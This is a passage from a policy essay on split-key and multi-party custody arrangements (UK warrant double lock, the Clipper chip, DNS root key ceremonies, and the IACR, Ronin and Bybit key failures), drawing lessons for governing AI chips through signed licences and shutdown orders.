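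IPCO has a similar problem with requests for communications data, such as who telephoned whom and when. It reports that public authorities increasingly mark these requests with a priority meant only for urgent needs. If that happened with warrants, approval after the event could gradually become normal.

### Do thirteen refusals prove rubber-stamping?

Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. Eight were for hacking devices, one for interception, one for a large set of personal data, and three for keeping legally privileged material. They refused about 0.2% of the roughly 7,200 applications they considered and had the power to refuse. For interception, they refused one in 3,059. Low numbers of refusals are normal, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025).

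Critics can reasonably say that a judge who approves 99.8% of applications provides no real check. Defenders reply that officials drop or improve weak applications because they know a judge will read them. A low refusal rate is consistent with both accounts. If officials could predict a judge's decisions perfectly, even a very strict judge would have no applications to refuse.

The refusal rate can't settle the argument, so it helps to look at what happens before a final decision. In 2024 commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases, seven times the number of refusals. In most of those cases the applicant supplied it or revised the application and then got approval. Even so, at least 98.5% of applications drew neither a refusal nor a recorded question. In 2019, according to IPCO, commissioners also refused some police applications for "thematic" hacking warrants and asked police forces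 for more information about others.

The picture is clearer for communications data because IPCO counts the applications it sends back. IPCO staff, not judges, make most of these decisions. In 2024 they rejected 65 of about 320,500 applications (0.02%) and returned 29,129 (9.1%) for more work, so counting only rejections would miss nearly all of the resistance. The most common reason for a return was that the applicant had not shown the data was necessary, though many returns concerned dates or accuracy.

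The share sent back fell from 10.6% in 2020 to 7.7% in 2023, which fits the claim that applicants learn what reviewers expect, but would also fit reviewers becoming more lenient. The rise to 9.1% in 2024 makes steadily growing leniency less likely, although IPCO attributes the increase partly to more complex applications.

These figures are good evidence that reviewers read the files, but weaker evidence that judges restrain ministers on the most important decisions. A better test would have outside lawyers with security clearance reassess a random sample of approved warrants without knowing the commissioner's decision. Publishing refusals of urgent warrants separately would also help, since officials have less time to prepare those applications.

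### Which emergencies can wait for a second approval

An air strike can't be undone, so in Bosnia both approvals had to come before the attack. The practical way to reduce delay was to give the UN's key to someone close to events who could decide quickly. Surveillance is easier to undo because recordings can be destroyed, but officials can still remember what was in them.

An emergency shutdown of an AI system, which operators can usually reverse, could follow the British procedure. A corrupt official could still misuse the power to act before getting approval, but only until the approval deadline. This limit would work only if the order lapsed automatically when the second key holder did not answer, and if the first official were barred from reissuing it the next day.

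Later approval is much less useful when the decision is whether to let a developer train a dangerous model. If the second key holder refuses after training has finished, the model already exists, and the developer may have copied it.

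## The Clipper chip: a government key split between two agencies

The British double lock makes it unlawful to intercept a call without a judge's approval, but it doesn't make an unapproved recording any harder to understand. In 1993 the US government proposed a wiretapping system that also had a technical barrier. Americans could buy telephones that scrambled their calls with a strong cipher, and the government would keep a spare key to each device, split between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. This is a form of key escrow, which means depositing a copy of a key with someone who may release it only under set conditions.

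In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls well enough to defeat a wiretap. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes the government's response in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a large number of the devices. The alternative used a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, which the White House announced on 16 April 1993. Using the chip was voluntary, but companies needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and the government offered much easier terms for products containing Clipper.

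### How the police would read a call

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes how the system worked. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent, secret 80-bit key, called the unit key. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key and used it to encrypt the conversation. The sending chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key, added its serial number and a checksum, and encrypted all of this with a "family key" common to all the chips. It sent the resulting package, called the law enforcement access field, at the start of the call.

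Police who already had authority for a wiretap would then go through five steps:

1. They ran the call through a special computer, which opened the outer layer of the access field and displayed the chip's serial number.
2. They sent the number to both agencies, certified that the wiretap was lawful, and gave its legal source and end date. A government attorney had to confirm this.
3. Two officers from each agency took its part of the unit key from a double-locked safe and carried it to the police on a floppy disk.
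4. The computer combined the two parts, unlocked the session key and decrypted the call.
5. When the authority for the wiretap ended, an officer erased the unit key and both agencies received confirmation.

The government called the two agencies escrow agents. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and the other was the Automated Systems Division at the Treasury. The designers planned to automate most of the process so that police could decrypt calls within two hours of certifying a wiretap.

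### Two strings that make a key

Splitting a key between two holders who must both take part needs none of Shamir's polynomials. Clipper used exclusive-or, an operation that compares two strings of binary digits and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. Here it is with a unit key of eight digits instead of 80:

| String | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 1011 0010 |
| NIST's component, chosen at random | 0110 1011 |
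| Treasury's component (exclusive-or of the two above) | 1101 1001 |

Comparing the two components in the same way gives back the key, 1011 0010. Neither agency can learn anything about the key from its own string. Given NIST's string, each of the 256 possible keys fits exactly one Treasury string, and all of them remain equally likely. For example, Treasury would hold 0110 1011 if the key were 0000 0000, and 1001 0100 if it were 1111 1111. If the designers had cut the 80-digit key in half instead, each agency would have known 40 digits and had only about a trillion possibilities to try for the rest.

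The police could not decrypt anything without both components, so each agency kept four copies of its component, two of them at a backup site. The copies protected against fire or sabotage without letting either agency act alone.

But the whole key still had to exist in several places. A workstation generated the key and then split it in a secure room, with officers from both agencies present. If one of them stepped out, everyone had to leave. The workstation derived each batch of keys from random numbers and typed input that the officers supplied, so anyone who secretly copied all these inputs could presumably have recomputed the batch. The police computer later reassembled the whole key. Because a telephone's unit key never changed, a copy that the police failed to erase would have decrypted every call the telephone made or received, before or after the authorized wiretap.

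### Two agencies under one president

Jo Ann Harris, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, described the escrow agents to a Senate subcommittee as "two independent entities". In *Key Escrow Encryption Program*, Harris (1994) said the government wanted agencies with a good reputation, experience with sensitive material and computers, and staff who could answer requests at any hour. She thought executive agencies made sense, "especially to get the system up and running".

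The two agencies were independent of each other but not of the president, who could dismiss the heads of both their departments. The rest of the system also belonged to the executive branch. The Justice Department sponsored it, wrote the rules for releasing keys and audited compliance with them. The NSA designed it, and the FBI was to be its first user. NIST held half of every key and also managed the whole programme.

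The agencies had little discretion either. The Attorney General's procedures stated that they "shall release" their key components after receiving a proper certification. Like the Pentagon officials who authenticate a nuclear order, they checked that a request came from the right people in the right form, but did not decide whether the wiretap was justified.

Harris answered that a judge had that say. Federal law required court authorization for wiretaps, even for the rare ones that began as emergencies. However, the escrow agents relied on the word of investigators and government attorneys that the authorization existed. A government set on illegal surveillance could have obtained the keys with a false certificate, without any judge knowing. The split protected well against a thief or one corrupt officer, but much less against an administration whose officials acted together.

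Giving one component to a court would have closed this gap, because the police could not have decrypted anything without the court's active help. But courts would have needed secure storage and staff on call day and night. Thirty-seven states had their own wiretap laws, so a federal court holding components would also have had to verify orders from state judges. These were problems of money and organization, and the government was willing to provide both for its own agencies.

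Later proposals moved the keys to private companies. A president cannot dismiss a company's staff, but the companies would have needed government certification and had to hand over keys within two hours of a request. Even a firm that kept its own keys would have had to hide their release from the employees whose messages the police were reading. Moving a key out of government achieves little if the new holder has no more right to refuse a request than the agencies had.

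### The case for the design

Harris told the senators that electronic surveillance had helped convict more than 22,000 felons in ten years, and that she worried criminal organizations would use ordinary encryption to hide from it. Clipper would give the public a cipher 16 million times stronger than the existing government standard, while the police kept only the access the law already allowed. The figure of 16 million reflects the number of possible keys, which doubles with each extra bit. Clipper's key was 24 bits longer than the old one.

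Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was the plan's best-known academic defender. She and Miles Smid argue in an article that the safeguards made the risk of unauthorized access negligible because no one could obtain a key alone. The officers who guarded the key components could watch the chips being programmed and deliver components to the police, but they could not program the chips themselves and had no machine that could decrypt a call. No employee needed to see a key, and logs would expose misuse that the other safeguards missed.

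Both authors had been involved in the programme. Smid managed it at NIST, and Denning was one of the outside experts the government invited to examine the secret cipher. Those experts found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. The article expressly does not assess how well the safeguards would work. When it appeared, the agencies had not yet released a component for a real wiretap, so there was no record by which to judge the safeguards.

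### The flaw Blaze found

In 1994 Blaze found a weakness in the chip itself, rather than in how the two agencies stored their key components. The NSA had given him a card containing a more advanced version of the chip. A receiving chip was supposed to decrypt a call only if it came with a genuine access field, but the check was weak. Someone could build a device that worked with ordinary Clipper products and kept the cipher's full protection, but sent an access field that was useless to the police. The police could not then have read the call even if both agencies had released the correct components.

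NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the technique was too slow for telephone calls and did not affect users' privacy. Both points were fair, and Blaze had made them himself. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would find it simpler to use a different device or encrypt the call a second time. This admission was damaging because Harris had told the Senate a month earlier that even many criminals would choose Clipper for its convenience.

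Splitting a key controls who can use a power, but it doesn't stop a device's owner from bypassing the key. If the owner of an AI chip can get it to skip the signature check, it makes no difference whether one state holds the signing key or ten states share it.

### Does splitting the key remove the danger?

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven computer security specialists, including Blaze, examined the plans that had followed Clipper. They concluded that the main risks came from the quick, secret access governments wanted, regardless of who held the keys. Such access requires extremely sensitive keys that somebody can reach at any hour for years. Without escrow, a telephone can destroy its session key after each call, so nobody can ever decrypt a recording.

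They accepted that splitting keys can make theft harder. But it at least doubles the cost of the agents, and it gives attackers new targets in the system that recombines the parts and the reassembled key. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, similarly warns that attackers would find a way to use kill switches.

Splitting the key gives less protection against forged requests. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might ask for keys, and an agent with two hours to reply would have little time to check whether a request was genuine. The person under surveillance would have the strongest reason to object, but must not find out about the request. Two agents who receive the same convincing forgery will probably both release their components, and a third probably would too. Shared weaknesses of this kind had the largest effect in the opening section's arithmetic.

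The 1997 report considered worldwide systems with millions of users, so its warnings about cost and complexity apply less to a few thousand telephones. Its argument about capability applies at any scale, because splitting a key makes abuse harder, but only keeping it from the government makes abuse impossible. Blaze made a similar point about Clipper. According to the National Academies, he said its key database had "amplified the risks extraordinarily" despite the split.

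All eleven specialists returned to the subject, with four new co-authors, when American and British leaders again demanded access to encrypted messages. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) wrote that engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but that the police's need for speed would make both impractical. This overstates the problem with splitting keys if the holders are computers, which can combine the shares in seconds. Clipper's designers had planned to send the key components electronically for speed. But if computers release the shares automatically, no person will notice when a request looks wrong.

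### Why nobody bought it

NIST adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it. More than 80% of these comments repeated points made by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, so the count partly reflects an organized campaign. Many people feared that a voluntary standard would be the first step towards banning other encryption.

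AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip, and the product cost over $1,000 when encryption software was becoming almost free. The government could not offer a software version because it kept the cipher secret, partly to stop people from using the cipher without the escrow feature.

Clipper appealed even less to foreign companies, which would have had to trust two agencies of the US government not to listen. Splitting the key between those agencies gave them little reassurance. Abelson and colleagues attribute the end of the escrow policy in 2000 to pressure from industry and resistance from some American allies. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was industry's warning that escrow would slow the American technology sector's global growth. Blaze puts more weight on the cost of hardware and the danger of the key database. All three explanations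 suggest that better safes and stricter procedures would not have saved the plan.

Police also did not lose the use of wiretaps as soon as predicted. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years police might understand no more than 40% of their wiretaps. According to Blaze's account of the official figures, police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Those figures exclude locked telephones and any wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption.

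### How much AI chips resemble Clipper

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats Clipper as an example of how not to build controls into hardware, because the chip contained a back door to private data. An operating licence for an AI chip does not need a back door, since people can sign it without seeing the owner's data.

That makes a stolen licensing key less harmful than stolen Clipper components in one respect. A thief with both Clipper components could have secretly decrypted calls recorded years earlier, and nobody could have made those calls private again. A thief with a licensing key could keep smuggled chips running or, if the chips also obeyed signed stop orders, shut them down. A shutdown could do great damage, but the owner would notice it immediately. Abelson and colleagues noted in their 1997 report that someone who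 loses a signing key can cancel it and get another, whereas the theft of an escrow agent's secrets could expose all its users. However, cancelling a key is much harder if the manufacturer has fixed the key's public half into the chip.

Chips would be more like Clipper if they also reported on their owners. CNAS describes mechanisms that could disclose how much computation a developer had used or what type of data it had trained a model on. It thinks good designs could do this without revealing the data or code. But key holders who can change a chip's rules might later require it to reveal more, which could give them a power closer to Clipper's.

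AI chips would also be harder to avoid. People who disliked Clipper could download other encryption software, but a company running a data centre needs physical chips. Foreign buyers would still have the same objection as in 1993. If a French hospital's computers needed a monthly licence signed by both the US Commerce and Treasury departments, the American president alone could stop the computers by telling either department not to sign.

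## The internet's root key: custody by volunteers from many countries

Since 2010, the operators of the internet's root key have shared custody of it with volunteers from many countries who do not work for the organizations that run the system. This is closer to what an AI treaty would need than Clipper's arrangement, in which both key holders belonged to one government.

### What the key signs

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for .org, .fr and every other ending. Internet providers look up names for their customers with computers called resolvers, many of which check signatures on the answers. Resolvers that check signatures already have the public half of the root key. The root key signs a second key, which signs the root zone. The signed root zone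 is used to verify the key of .org, and so on down to example.org.

Somebody who stole the root key could sign a second key of their own and use that second key to sign a false root zone. They would still have to intercept a victim's traffic to deliver it, but the victim's resolver would then accept it as genuine, and the thief could send the victim's email to the wrong server.

ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, manages the root zone. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the root key and publishes its rules under an older name, IANA. The American company Verisign keeps the second key. This separation is unusual because one organization runs both keys for most zones, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

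### Inside a key ceremony

PTI holds a signing ceremony every quarter at one of two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers called crypto officers, and nobody may serve both. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to activate the key: three of the site's officers and four others in separate staff roles. The steps below follow IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022):

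1. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room. Neither may enter without the other.
2. Two safe controllers open one safe each. The first safe contains the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the root key. The second contains the officers' deposit boxes.
3. Each box needs two metal keys, one that the officer has brought and one that the administrator keeps. Inside is the officer's smart card, in a tamper-evident bag.
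4. Three officers' cards and a PIN activate the module.
5. The administrator loads a file of Verisign's keys for the next quarter from portable media, because the signing computer has no network connection. A Verisign representative can read out the file's fingerprint by loudspeaker phone, so that everyone present can compare it.
6. The module signs the keys, the administrator exports the signatures, and the staff deactivate the module.

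Everyone at the ceremony follows a script that PTI's security staff write beforehand. Outside witnesses may attend, and IANA publishes the scripts and video recordings online, although *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) calls the process "covert". The officers are witnesses as well as key holders, and *Trusted Community Representative Roles* lists reporting back to the wider internet community among their duties. IANA (2026) reports that auditors found no exceptions in the handling of the root key for the year to November 2025, the sixteenth time in a row.

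The module stores the whole root key, and the smart cards do not contain shares of it. The module is designed not to use the key until three cards are presented, so the threshold depends on the module working as its maker intended.

PTI does use secret sharing for its backups. It keeps encrypted copies of the root key at both sites and has split the key that decrypts them among seven other volunteers, called recovery key share holders. Any five of them can rebuild the decryption key. Each keeps a share in a bank deposit box or similar place and must prove once a year that it is still there. PTI would need these volunteers if it lost its working modules, but not for an ordinary ceremony.

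### What the thresholds protect against

PTI claims that if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a complete group of colluders is below one in a million. This is correct if two people are available for each of the four staff roles. The chance that at least one of two is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the chance of this happening in all four roles is about 0.009%. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying the chances for the staff roles and the officers gives roughly one in three million.

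That calculation assumes people become dishonest independently. The staff all work for PTI or ICANN, so a manager or a court might be able to order them all to act together. The officers would then be the only check, and the chance of collusion would rise to 0.38%, or about one in 270.

Even that figure assumes that the staff need the officers' cooperation. The officers' cards stay in the operator's safe, behind locks that a locksmith could presumably drill. The staff would also need the PIN, but the officers all use the same one. The risk of discovery is the key's main protection from its operator, because the officers would find a drilled lock or a torn bag at the next ceremony.

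The officers have much less power to block a signing than to expose a secret one. Each site needs three of its seven officers to sign, so five would have to refuse to block a signing there, and PTI could then move the ceremony to the other site. Blocking both sites would take ten of the fourteen officers. PTI has good reason to make this difficult, because no contract obliges the volunteers to turn up, and if nobody signed new keys, the old signatures would eventually expire and resolvers that check them would stop finding names.

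### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The schedule leaves time to fix problems. PTI must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter it serves. In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open, and the ceremony took place four days late, on 16 February. Verisign did not need the new signatures until 1 April, so the delay did not affect internet users. A scheme that gave AI chips a new licence every week would have far less time to recover from a delay.

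The pandemic was a harder test because the volunteers could not travel. Staff held the April 2020 ceremony in California, using the volunteers' box keys on their behalf while the volunteers watched remotely. The staff also prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody had to meet again until 2021. For that ceremony, the staff in one building had everything physically needed to use the key.

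The present rules allow advance signing in a disaster. Normally, no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. If PTI doubts it can hold the next ceremonies, it may sign further ahead and lock the extra signatures away until they come within that limit. PTI and Verisign must consent, and their executives must approve. The rules do not require the volunteers' consent.

Advance signing prevents an accidental stop, but it weakens the officers' ability to refuse. If they had objected to something ICANN did in the summer of 2020, boycotting ceremonies would have had no effect for months. A stock of signed licences for AI chips would weaken a dissenting government in the same way.

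### Replacing the key

ICANN has replaced the root key twice. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* covers both. ICANN planned the first replacement for 2017 but postponed it by a year because some resolvers did not seem ready. The new key took over on 11 October 2018, and ICANN reported only minor disruption.

The second replacement took longer to prepare. PTI generated a new key in April 2023 but never used it, because the hardware modules were nearing the end of their supported life, as an ICANN presentation hosted on NOG.fi explains. More volunteers would not have helped, since all of them depended on the same equipment. PTI generated another key on new modules a year later and published its public half in January 2025.

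That key began signing on 11 October 2026, 21 months after publication. Resolvers can automatically accept a new key after seeing it signed by the old one for 30 days, and ICANN reported in July that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had done so. Resolvers that did not report may well have been less prepared. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned but that some systems had reportedly had problems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

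The known failures were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, found no major outage. An administrator reported that mail was stuck on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an ASUS router said the router's built-in software had only the old key.

The router's owner could turn off signature checking until the manufacturer updated the software, but the owner of an AI chip with a public key fixed at the factory could not turn off the checks or replace the key through a software update.

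PTI's rules schedule a new root key after five years of operation, but the first two keys each signed for about eight years, according to the dates in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. To finish the October change, IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it in March.

### Who decides what the root zone contains

The volunteers help to authorize the keys that sign the root zone, but they have no say over its entries.

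| Act | Who carries it out | Volunteers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check and accept a change to the root zone | PTI | None |
| Edit the zone and sign it, daily | Verisign | None |
| Sign Verisign's keys, quarterly | PTI | 3 of 7 officers at the site |
| Rebuild the key that decrypts the backups | PTI | 5 of 7 share holders |
| Approve emergency departures from the rules | PTI's management | None |

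Suppose ICANN decided to remove .fr from the root zone. PTI would process the change, and Verisign would sign the new zone with a key that the officers had approved weeks before. The officers might not learn of the change until it was public. At the next ceremony they could refuse to approve Verisign's keys, but that would put the whole system at risk to protest the removal of one entry.

Until 2016 the US government had a say in such changes. ICANN ran the root key "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010), and the department also authorized changes to the root zone. The department's 2008 plans for signing the root included *Proposed Process Flow No. 3*, a chart in which an "Administrator" authorizes both zone changes and new keys before anyone carries them out. The Administrator was the department itself,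 so its authorization amounted to a second approval after ICANN's.

Commerce announced in 2014 that it would give up this role, and ruled out passing it to other governments or an intergovernmental body. Its contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. Verisign used to maintain the root zone under an agreement with the government, and now does so under a contract with ICANN.

The reform therefore removed one state's approval without giving any other state a key. This was a reasonable way to reassure countries that disliked American control, and it made political interference with individual entries less routine. But it doesn't show whether several governments can share a veto, as many proposals for AI chips would require.

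### Foreign volunteers, American buildings

The officers' different nationalities make it harder for a government to gain control by pressuring its own citizens. A government that threatened one officer's job or family would still need two more officers from the same site, as well as the staff. Foreign witnesses also make it harder to keep a ceremony secret. An American court might order ICANN's employees not to discuss it, but would struggle to enforce that order against an officer who had gone home to another country.

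The volunteers' different nationalities offer much less protection against the US government. The modules and the officers' cards are in American buildings, both signing organizations are American, and California law governs PTI's rules. The government could try to get a court to order Verisign to sign an altered root zone, and no volunteer would need to take part. It could also close both sites and let the signatures expire, though this would harm American internet users too.

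PTI's practice statement allows it to disclose confidential information in response to a subpoena, and the statement lists private keys as confidential information. This may be standard legal wording that nobody intended to cover the root key, and the module is designed not to release the key unencrypted. However, the rules don't commit PTI to resisting a subpoena for the key.

Moving one site abroad would solve only part of this problem. If the Virginia site were in Switzerland, the United States could no longer stop the ceremonies by closing buildings. But either site can sign without the other, so the Swiss government could try to seize a working module, and the United States would still have one within its reach. To prevent either state from using the key alone, PTI would have to require both sites for every signature, but then either state could again block signing.

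Resolver operators are also protected because they choose which public key to trust. If the United States misused the root key, operators elsewhere could install a different key and use another root zone. Switching would be slow and might split the internet, but the possibility gives ICANN a strong reason to behave well. A data centre whose chips accept only one factory-installed key could not switch to another.

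The ceremonies are good evidence that an international group can guard a key for years, if its task is to witness a scheduled act and check it against a script. In an emergency, key holders would have less time and more to decide. If somebody stole the root key, PTI would aim to publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours, with approval from its own executives and a policy committee of PTI and ICANN representatives. That might be too slow for shutting down a dangerous AI system, and the key holders would also have to judge whether the danger was real. The crypto officers have never had to make that kind of decision.

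## Lost and stolen key shares: the IACR election, Ronin and Bybit

The root key's volunteers have to keep their shares safe, stay independent of one another and know what they are signing. Between 2022 and 2025, three other groups that split control among key holders each failed on one of these points. The IACR, a society of cryptographers, lost a share. Ronin, a gaming network, let one company gain control of too many keys. Staff at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved a theft because their screens showed something else.

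### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) has about 2,500 members, who study codes and ciphers. In autumn 2025 they voted online for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, open-source software that encrypts each ballot, and the three members of the election committee were the decryption trustees. According to heise online's *WTF*, each trustee generated a public and a private key, and counting the votes required all three private keys.

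The association chose this 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could secretly work out the result or read individual votes. In effect, the full key was the sum of the trustees' three secret numbers. No single party had ever held the full key, so nobody could restore a trustee's number if it was lost.

Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. Yung is a well-known cryptographer at Google, so the loss was hardly due to a lack of expertise. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, quotes the association calling it "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The election's public page showed that one part was missing, so members could confirm why there was no result.

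The association cancelled the election and opened a new one on 21 November, with the same candidates and electoral roll. The rerun was due to close on 20 December, almost five weeks after the first vote. Everyone who had voted had to vote again. For comparison, the 2022 election received 645 votes (IACR, 2022).

Yung resigned as a trustee. The association replaced him, promised clearer written procedures for looking after keys, and changed the rule so that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. heise online calls this a slight weakening of security. By the opening section's arithmetic, the new rule makes paralysis much less likely but capture more likely. That is a good trade for a society's election. Two dishonest trustees could learn how people voted, which would be a serious breach of trust, but they could not easily falsify the count because Helios lets outsiders verify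 it.

The new trustee was Michel Abdalla, the association's president, whose post was one of the seven up for election (IACR, 2025). Nothing suggests that he misused the trustee role, but an outsider would have been more independent.

An alternative to lowering the threshold is for a trustee to keep a sealed backup of a private key, as the Clipper agencies did with their key components. The backup would give a thief another place to steal the key from, but the thief would still need keys from all three trustees.

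The IACR could rerun its election within days because it needed only a new key. If three governments had to sign every instruction to a fleet of AI chips and one lost its share, the key would be harder to replace. Chips with the old public key fixed in their circuits would never accept another instruction. If the chips also needed new licences to keep running, they would stop permanently when the last licence expired.

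### Nine keys, at most six organizations

Ronin is a blockchain, a record of transactions that several computers maintain together. The company Sky Mavis built it for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money to and from Ronin through a "bridge", which held their deposits and paid out a withdrawal when at least five of the nine validators, the computers that check transactions, had signed it.

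Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, and Axie DAO, a separate organization linked to the game, ran another. Ronin's public reports on the theft do not name the operators of the other four, so the nine keys represented six organizations at most. Sky Mavis needed only one more signature to control the bridge, which put it in a similar position to the president with extra shares in Shamir's example.

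Sky Mavis got access to that signature in November 2021, when it asked Axie DAO to help hand out free transactions because the game had so many users. Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022).

Attackers then tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a fraudulent message and used the employee's access to enter the company's network. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) describes how the attackers took control of the company's four validators and obtained Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server that handled free transactions. On 23 March 2022 they made two withdrawals worth around $622 million, by Fortune's (2022) estimate. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

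The table shows how far the real threshold had fallen. Every row except the first assumes that six separate organizations held the nine keys. All rows use the opening section's invented 10% chance of capturing each organization.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Fewest organizations to capture | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine organizations with one key each | 5 | 5 | 0.089% |
| Sky Mavis has four keys | 5 | 2 | 4.1% |
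| Sky Mavis can also sign for Axie DAO | 5 | 1 | 10% |
| Permission revoked, threshold raised | 8 | 5 | 0.005% |

In the second row, an attacker who has captured Sky Mavis must also capture any one of five other organizations. The chance of capturing at least one is 41%, so with a 10% chance of capturing Sky Mavis, the risk is 4.1%. In the third row, the attacker needs only Sky Mavis, so the nine keys give no more protection than one. Concentrating keys in one company raised the risk about 46-fold, and the forgotten permission then more than doubled it.

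Adding validators helps only if different organizations run them and protect them separately. Ronin's claim that the "root cause" of the attack was its small number of validators is therefore at best incomplete. If Sky Mavis had run eleven of twenty-one validators under a majority rule, the same break-in would have given the attackers control without Axie DAO's signature.

The signatures were valid, so the bridge processed the theft as two ordinary withdrawals. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Sky Mavis admitted that it had no proper system for monitoring large outflows, and promised that a person would have to approve withdrawals as large as the stolen ones. A threshold makes theft harder but does not detect a successful theft, so key holders also need someone to watch how the power is used.

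Sky Mavis also raised the threshold from five signatures to eight on the day it discovered the theft. It had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind or got stuck, and such failures matter more when eight must sign. With nine independent validators, each unavailable 5% of the time, an 8-of-9 rule would fail about 7% of the time, against 0.003% for 5-of-9. Any two validators could now block a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis could do so alone if it still ran more than one. It also planned to add validators, which could reduce this problem if the threshold did not rise as fast.

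The more immediate harm was a three-month interruption. Sky Mavis closed the bridge on 29 March and at first expected to reopen it by the end of April, but the redesign and audits took until late June. The company raised $150 million from investors towards repaying users, less than a quarter of the loss, and promised to cover the rest from its own funds. While the bridge was closed, Ronin's customers could make some withdrawals through another exchange, Binance. A country's hospitals might have no such alternative if they depended on AI chips controlled by a similar group and lost access to them for three months.

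### Several signatures on one false picture

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 without losing control of its keys. Several authorized people signed what they thought was a routine transfer from one of the company's reserve wallets, which they had prepared on a website run by another company, Safe. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code so that it displayed the expected transfer but sent the signers' devices a different instruction.

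That instruction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers, who then emptied the wallet without any more signatures. Each signer used a small hardware device that kept the private key off the internet. The devices protected the keys but did not show the instruction in a form the signers could understand, so the signers relied on the website. The FBI attributed this theft to North Korea as well.

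More signers would have helped if each of them had checked the instruction in a different way. If each had a one-in-three chance of noticing something wrong and stopping the transfer, the chance that nobody noticed would be 30% with three signers and 9% with six. But if they all look at the same false display, and it gives no sign of tampering, nobody will notice however many signers there are. Whoever controlled the display could get the signers to sign, so that person effectively held all the keys needed for the transfer.

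An independent check would have to start from the data that the hardware device was about to sign. The signer could load this data into a different supplier's program, on a different computer, to list what the instruction would do. For a payment, the list should include the recipient, the amount and any change to the wallet's own program. The signer would then compare this list with a description of the payment obtained another way, such as by telephoning the person who requested it.

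Without this second description, Bybit's signers could not have discovered the fraud by comparing fingerprints, as Verisign and the root key's custodians do. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and two files with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical. The signers all approved the same malicious instruction, so their fingerprints would have matched. To discover the fraud, they would have had to compare that fingerprint with one calculated separately from the transfer they meant to make.

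Safe rebuilt its servers, replaced its credentials, and restored the service in stages. Bybit covered the loss with loans and purchases of ether, and customers could still withdraw their money. Safe's repairs removed the attackers but could not make the website an independent check on itself. To get an independent check, Bybit would have to use a second supplier and give every transfer some skilled attention, which is tedious when almost all of them are genuine.

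An easier precaution would be to delay unusual instructions. A wallet could pay small sums immediately but wait a day before accepting a new controlling program, which would give someone time to see what the signers had actually approved. The delay would also slow urgent repairs to a flawed program.

### When the key holders are states

States would face all these problems, and some would be harder for them to solve. When Yung lost his key, nobody disputed that the IACR could appoint another trustee. If rival governments claim a state's key share after a coup, the chips will accept a valid signature from whichever one holds the share. The 1991 Moscow coup plotters could have acquired a third nuclear briefcase through the ordinary rules of succession, and a treaty that simply gives a share to "the government" would have the same weakness.

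The other states could agree to issue new shares and leave out the disputed one. But if they can do that after a coup, they can also exclude a lawful government that keeps refusing to sign. A treaty could require an outside court to confirm that a government had lost its claim, though the court might take months, and somebody would have to decide what happened to the chips in the meantime. An ordinary election can also cause trouble, because a new government may withhold a signature its predecessor promised.

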